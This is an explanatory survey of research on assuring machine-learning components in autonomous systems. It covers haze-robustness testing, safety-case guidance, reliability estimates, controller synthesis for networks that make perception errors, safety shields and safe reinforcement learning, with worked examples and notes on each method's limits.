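*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested networks against haze, blur and changes in contrast. Calinescu co-wrote the paper, along with researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Haze is the simplest of the three. At haze level ε, between 0 and 1, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. White haze (C = 1) at level 0.5 brightens a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.6, and at level 1 it turns the whole image white.

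For each image, DeepCert looks for the haze level at which the network's answer becomes wrong. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and continues halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. Repeating this for a whole test set gives a curve of accuracy against haze.

Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to recognise seven German speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clear images scored 98.8%, but another, which scored 98.4%, did better above a haze level of about 0.7 and coped better with changes in contrast. Accuracy on clear images is therefore a poor guide to which network to use in haze. They suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch networks as conditions change. The idea is the same as switching sensors on the underwater vehicle.

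The conventional robustness measure could be equally misleading. For one image, two networks tolerated the same change of 0.002 per pixel, but one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

Trying individual haze levels can also miss errors at levels in between. For stronger guarantees, DeepCert can use Marabou, a program that searches the whole range of haze up to a given limit for a level at which the network is wrong. The researchers ran it on 30 images for each of two traffic-sign networks, and its results matched those of ordinary testing every time. But on one CIFAR-10 image, testing found the first error at a haze level of 0.365, while Marabou found one at 0.0723. After that earlier error, the network was correct again by 0.18 and then went wrong again.

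These guarantees are narrow. The haze is uniform, the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers used Marabou only for haze and only on their smallest networks. The curves also make signs with one speed limit seem almost immune to haze, but only because the networks gave that answer for a blank image. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) cites DeepCert and continues the move towards studying changes that occur in practice.

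### AMLAS: building the safety case

Developers still have to turn test results into an argument that the component is safe enough. ENTRUST had already linked verification results to an assurance case for self-adaptive software. For learned components, York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It grew out of a 2020 paper on argument patterns by Chiara Picardi, Paterson, Richard Hawkins, Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. The same five and Yan Jia wrote the guidance that followed in 2021.

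AMLAS has six stages, and each adds part of the argument and the evidence for it. The last four match the four stages in the survey by Ashmore and colleagues. The example here is an imaginary car that reads speed-limit signs:

| Stage | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Establish what the system's safety requires of the component | The car must not exceed the limit because it misread a sign |
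| 2. Safety requirements | Turn this into requirements that they can check on the model | A maximum error rate, including in haze up to a stated level |
| 3. Data management | Specify and collect suitable data, and justify the choice | Images of every sign in different weather and light |
| 4. Model learning | Train the model and record why they chose its design | Compare several networks |
| 5. Model verification | Check the requirements on data not used in training | Run DeepCert on a separate set of images |
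| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, test the whole system and plan for errors | Slow down if the camera's view is too poor |

The first two stages matter because a classifier is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Reading 30 as 80 is much more dangerous than reading 80 as 30, but both count as one mistake in an accuracy figure. The method's weakness is that it organises evidence without strengthening it. If the only evidence for stage 5 is high neuron coverage, the argument will be well organised but unconvincing.

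*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It illustrates the resulting method, AMLAS-RL, with a delivery vehicle that learns to drive to its destination. The vehicle generates its own data as it explores, whereas an image classifier learns from data that engineers have already collected. The reward that engineers design in stage 4 affects where the vehicle goes, and therefore the data that stage 3 covers. The paper leaves open how to handle this overlap. It also proposes a larger trial with a physical robot, which would have to show that evidence from training in simulation still holds in the real world.

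### How often will a classifier fail?

Zhao's work is about estimating how likely a network is to be wrong about its next input, which neither coverage nor DeepCert does. Estimating this probability is the central problem of the software-reliability research in which Zhao trained at City. Zhao had already co-written papers with Lorenzo Strigini and others on what road testing can show about the safety of autonomous vehicles.

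In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the possible inputs into small regions, or cells. For each cell, they estimate the network's error rate and the probability that an input encountered in use falls in that cell. The input probabilities for all the cells make up the operational profile. To get the overall probability of misclassification, they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

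Suppose a sign classifier meets clear weather 70% of the time, light haze 25% and thick haze 5%, with error rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Its overall failure probability is:

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0082

That is about one mistake in 122 signs. Thick haze is the rarest condition but contributes 0.005, or 61%, of the total error rate, so improving the classifier in clear weather would hardly help.

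The result depends on the operational profile being right. If thick haze actually occurs 10% of the time and clear weather 65%, the failure probability rises to about 0.013, although the network hasn't changed. Assessors have to assume that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and that these conditions will stay the same, so they need a new estimate if, for example, a car moves from Madrid to Manchester.

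The error rates are also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate in clear weather is below 0.001, testers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Each cell also has to be small enough for all the images in it to have the same correct label, but dividing the brightness range of each pixel in an MNIST image into just two halves would produce 2<sup>784</sup> cells, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. Assessors can examine only a tiny fraction of these and have to estimate the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore attach confidence levels to their results, and acknowledge that the method shows how difficult the assessment is.

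Nobody at York co-wrote the paper, but two people from Dstl did, including Alec Banks, Gerasimou's former technical partner. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) then combined reliability estimates with safety arguments, which is also the purpose of AMLAS.

The methods from York and Liverpool could complement each other. DeepCert shows how accuracy falls as haze thickens, and an operational profile would show how often each level occurs. Multiplying the two would give a failure probability for a particular road or region, which engineers could use in a Markov model of the whole vehicle.

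## How do they verify autonomous systems that learn?

A classifier's mistakes matter only when they affect what the robot does, so a missed obstacle is harmless if the robot was about to stop anyway. The group's main method for handling such mistakes is DeepDECS, which Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. DeepDECS treats a neural network as an unreliable sensor rather than trying to prove it correct. It puts the sensor's error rates into a Markov model of the whole system and searches for a controller that can tolerate them.

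### How DeepDECS works

1. Engineers write a Markov model of the system as if the network never made mistakes.
2. They run the network on a test set and count its errors, separately for inputs that pass and fail certain checks.
3. A program adds the error rates to the model. The controller in the model now reacts to the network's answer, because it has no access to the true situation.
4. A search tries out different controllers, runs a probabilistic model checker on each, and keeps those that meet the requirements with the best trade-offs.

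The paper uses two checks on the network's answers. One requires the network to be at least 80% confident, after an adjustment that makes the confidence score more realistic. The other requires proof that no very small change to the input would alter the answer. The checks also run while the system operates, so the controller can act on an answer that passes and be more careful with one that fails.

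Suppose a robot faces an obstacle at 20% of its decisions, and the network misses 5% of obstacles. If the robot always acts on the network's output, its chance of a collision is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 per decision, or about 0.096 over ten independent decisions. Suppose also that 80% of inputs pass a check, and that the network misses only 1% of the obstacles in those. (It must then miss 21% in the rest, to average 5%.) If the robot waits whenever an input fails the check, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0016 per decision, or about 0.016 over ten, but the robot waits on 20% of inputs.

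### A mobile robot and an inattentive driver

The first case study is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints while another vehicle moves nearby. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the two are on course to collide, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The other vehicle is present 80% of the time and on a collision course in 25% of those cases, so a robot that never waited would collide 20% of the time. The controller must give the robot at least a 90% chance of completing its journey without a collision, in as short a time as possible.

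The confidence check divided the test inputs as follows:

| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test inputs | 59% | 41% |
| Collision courses that the network missed | 7% | 11% |
| Safe courses that it reported as dangerous | 5% | 50% |

The check made only a modest difference to missed collisions. It was much better at showing which warnings were likely to be real. Of the warnings that passed, 65% were real, compared with 25% of those that failed. These percentages come from 49,000 test samples, although the paper elsewhere describes a test set of about 4,000.

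Either check gave better trade-offs between safety and speed than no check, and using both was slightly better still. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. The model's predictions for these were too pessimistic in this case, and only two appeared to meet the 90% requirement.

The second case study concerns cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Its data came from people in a driving simulator. The controller can use any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, and must limit both the risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip.

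With both checks, there are twelve possible situations (three answers from the network, each with four combinations of check results) and eight combinations of alerts for each. That makes about 69 billion possible controllers, so the researchers searched with EvoChecker, which ran for five hours on five processors. The confidence check helped much more than the robustness check. When the researchers ignored the network's errors, none of the controllers appeared to meet both limits. Running both checks took about 0.11 seconds per prediction, fast enough for a system that has 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

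The paper includes a proof that adding a check cannot make the best available controller worse, since a controller can ignore a useless check. But the proof assumes the error rates are known. In practice, each extra check splits the test data into twice as many groups, which leaves fewer examples for estimating each rate.

### What if the error rates are wrong?

A more serious objection is that the network may make more mistakes in use than it did on the test data. Calinescu and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a vision system trained in summer that then encounters snow. If the network in the illustrative case above missed 4% of obstacles in the inputs that passed, instead of 1%, the risk over ten decisions would be 0.062, but the controller would still act as if it were the original 0.016.

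The model also assumes that each classification is independent of the previous ones, even when a robot waits and looks again at the same scene. In practice, if glare hid an obstacle the first time, it may well hide it again.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes a self-adaptive version of DeepDECS, which updates the network, remeasures its error rates and synthesises a new controller while the system is in use. This addresses slow changes, such as the arrival of winter, if someone can supply correctly labelled data from the new conditions.

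Another response is to verify the system for a range of rates. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, which three of the COVE researchers (Zhao, Gerasimou and Calinescu) wrote with Imrie. The rates are how often events happen to a robot, rather than how often a classifier errs. Bayesian methods combine earlier beliefs with new observations, and the usual difficulty is justifying the beliefs. The paper's methods therefore accept rough beliefs from experts, with separate methods for events that happen regularly and those that happen at most once.

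For regular events, such as failed attempts at a task, experts give a range for the rate, λ<sub>0</sub>, and state how many hours of observation their opinion is worth, t<sub>0</sub>. After n events in t hours, the estimate is:

(t<sub>0</sub> × λ<sub>0</sub> + n) / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

Suppose the experts expect 0.1 to 0.3 failures per hour, and their opinion counts as much as 10 to 20 hours of observation. If the robot then fails 4 times in 20 hours, the lowest estimate is (20 × 0.1 + 4)/40 = 0.15 and the highest is (20 × 0.3 + 4)/40 = 0.25.

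One-off events, such as catastrophic damage, are harder because the only evidence is that they have not happened yet. The experts say only how confident they are that the rate lies within certain limits. Infinitely many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method finds the lowest and highest estimates they could produce. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that the damage rate is below 1 per 1,000 hours, and certain that it is below 10. The estimate starts between 0.1 and 1.9 per 1,000 hours. After 500 hours without damage, it is between about 0.01 and 1.1.

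These ranges limit the estimate and may not contain the true rate, although the paper describes them as containing the true values. In this example, a rate of 5 per 1,000 hours would fit the experts' beliefs, and a robot with that rate would still have about an 8% chance of running for 500 hours undamaged.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet if necessary. The robot had to clean as many chains as possible while keeping the risk of mission failure below 5% and saving enough energy to finish. Before each cleaning attempt, it updated the rates and verified its options again. At the third chain, all the options were acceptable at first. Two failed attempts used up energy and lowered the estimated reliability of cleaning, which ruled out the most ambitious plans, but the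 remaining options allowed a third attempt, which succeeded. The robot had skipped one chain by the time it reached the last.

The method assumes that the robot's state is known, which is not the case when its classifier is unreliable. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), who are not at York, combine the two kinds of uncertainty in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They calculate confidence intervals for a classifier's error rates from limited data, track which states the robot might be in, and block actions that could be too dangerous. This improved safety over existing methods in four case studies.

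### Shields for imperfect perception

A shield is a component that blocks dangerous actions. Scarbro and Mangal had already worked on one with the York team in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025). DeepDECS designs a complete controller, whereas a shield can be added to an existing one.

The paper's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera. Its network normally gives one estimate of the aircraft's position. A statistical technique called conformal prediction makes it give a set of positions instead, large enough to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable from every position in the set. For instance, it blocks a left turn if the aircraft may be either on the centre line or close to the left edge. In the case study, the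 aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe position with this shield than with one that used a single estimate.

The guarantee covers only one action at a time and assumes perfect perception afterwards. It also needs calibration images that are representative of those the aircraft will encounter, so the objection about snow applies here too. Sometimes no action is acceptable, and a person may have to take over.

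The paper's proof for a whole journey applies only to systems that have perfect perception and never run out of acceptable actions. Even for these systems, the limit is loose. If the shield allows a risk of up to 1% at each step, the proven limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 50 steps is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%.

### Making reinforcement learning safer

The methods above protect systems whose networks have finished training. Reinforcement learning is harder to do safely, because the software learns from its mistakes and some of them are dangerous. AMLAS-RL helps engineers argue that the resulting system is safe, but they also need ways to make it safer.

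In an early approach from George Mason's doctoral work, engineers first write a simplified Markov model of the task. A probabilistic model checker then identifies high-level plans, called abstract policies, that meet the safety requirements, and the software has to learn within one of these plans. For a robot crossing a guarded building, the plan might set which doorways to use and leave the robot to learn how to move within each room. The approach gives verified limits on risk, but only if engineers know enough about the dangers to model them in advance.

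ADVICE does not need that knowledge. A team including Bethell, Gerasimou, Calinescu and Imrie describes it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024). The software first trains for 1,000 episodes with no protection. ADVICE then labels actions that led straight to a crash as unsafe and those that led straight to success as safe, and trains a neural network to place similar examples close together.

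From then on, ADVICE compares each proposed action with the five nearest examples. By default, at least four must be safe. If too few are, ADVICE looks for alternatives that pass the same test and picks the one with the highest expected reward. The threshold rises to five when crashes become more frequent and can fall to three when they become rarer. If no alternative passes, the original action goes ahead, so ADVICE reduces danger but doesn't eliminate it.

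The researchers compared ADVICE with five other methods on a simulated car that has to reach goals or press buttons without hitting obstacles. ADVICE reduced safety violations by about 50%. The method that came closest, DDPG-Lag, adds penalties for violations to an ordinary learning algorithm. ADVICE reached the goals about as often as the other methods but earned less reward, partly because its car drove around a wall of obstacles while others went through the gaps. When the researchers doubled the time limit on one task, the difference in reward nearly disappeared.

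The main drawback is the 1,000 episodes of unprotected training. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE still had fewer violations in the long run than DDPG-Lag, which applied its penalties from the start. Unprotected training is acceptable in a simulator, but nobody would let a real car crash repeatedly while it learned. It may be more practical to train the shield on one task and transfer it to a similar one. When the researchers tried this, violations fell by more than half.

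One of the rival methods used a conservative safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of each action and deliberately overestimates it. Bethell and colleagues argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that such critics often overestimate in the wrong places. If the predicted cost is high everywhere, the predictions don't show which way leads out of danger. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, concentrates the overestimates where its predictions are uncertain and the predicted cost is above average. It also creates artificial examples to fill gaps in the data.

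The error in the direction and steepness of predicted costs fell by about 83%, and rewards were competitive or better. Safety violations fell by about 40% according to the abstract, but by "up to 40%" according to the introduction, so the typical improvement may be smaller. Unlike ADVICE, the method needs a numerical measure of cost during training, such as the distance to a hazard.

### Explaining a robot's plan

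The people who work with a robot may also need to understand its plans. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, including Calinescu and Gerasimou, 2026) presents COMPASS, which uses language models to explain such plans. In one of the paper's two case studies, three robots and a worker have to prepare foundations and install wiring and plumbing on a building site. A roboticist and a finance manager would want different explanations of the same plan, and either might take in less at the end of a shift.

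COMPASS represents the user with a Markov model that has hidden states for attention and understanding, which it estimates from how the user responds. It then chooses the tone, structure and level of detail that the user is most likely to accept, and writes the language model's instructions accordingly. The researchers generated 72 explanations with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and ran a study with 32 people. They present the results as a proof of concept.

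Verification in COMPASS covers the choice of instructions but not the text the language model writes, and a user may well accept a clear explanation that misdescribes the plan. COMPASS also uses a language model to turn a written description of the task into input for the planner, and an expert can check that step before the plan proceeds.

### Leaving the intended operating conditions

COMPASS appeared in April 2026 at SEAMS, a conference on self-adaptive systems. At the same conference, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of unfamiliar conditions with *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. Gerasimou is again a co-author, but Calinescu is not. "ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work.

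Their method, SAVE, divides those conditions into situations. For an autonomous ship, a situation might combine the density of two types of vessel nearby (none, low or high) with the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. A Markov model contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, or to a failure. SAVE updates these at sea and checks the requirements again. If the ship violates one, SAVE finds the situation with the worst violation and changes the model so that the ship goes no further once it gets there, which in practice means an emergency stop. SAVE repeats this until the model meets the requirements or it reaches a limit (four situations in the tests).

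SAVE removed the violations in 14 of 20 simulated variants, while a fixed controller failed in all of them. But the requirements were very lenient. One allowed any probability below 95% of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations. The tests therefore show that the adaptation mechanism works, but not that the ship would be safe. They also represented unfamiliar conditions as random changes to the probabilities of moving between known situations, which leaves out any situation that engineers had not anticipated.

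Imrie discussed the wider problem in an interview with the University of York in July 2026. International rules govern how ships pass each other, and engineers can program those. But if another vessel doesn't appear to be following the rules, a ship has to avoid a collision, even if that means departing from them. Imrie doubts that anyone could yet program this flexibility in a way they could test with confidence, and thinks that changing the rules to suit AI would make life much harder for seafarers.

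There is also very little data on how autonomous ships affect real traffic. Crews who distrust such a ship may steer differently around it, the ship will respond, and shipping as a whole could change in ways that nobody examined during assurance. Putting the ship to sea would then change the probabilities that a method like SAVE uses in its model.

Imrie sees similar difficulties in robot swarms and in the interactions between a single robot's components. Imrie considers the behaviour that emerges from them "incredibly difficult, if not impossible" to predict. Techniques exist for measuring roughly how much emergence is taking place, and Imrie is interested in using them to monitor deployed systems. A high reading could prompt engineers to investigate, though it would not show what was happening.
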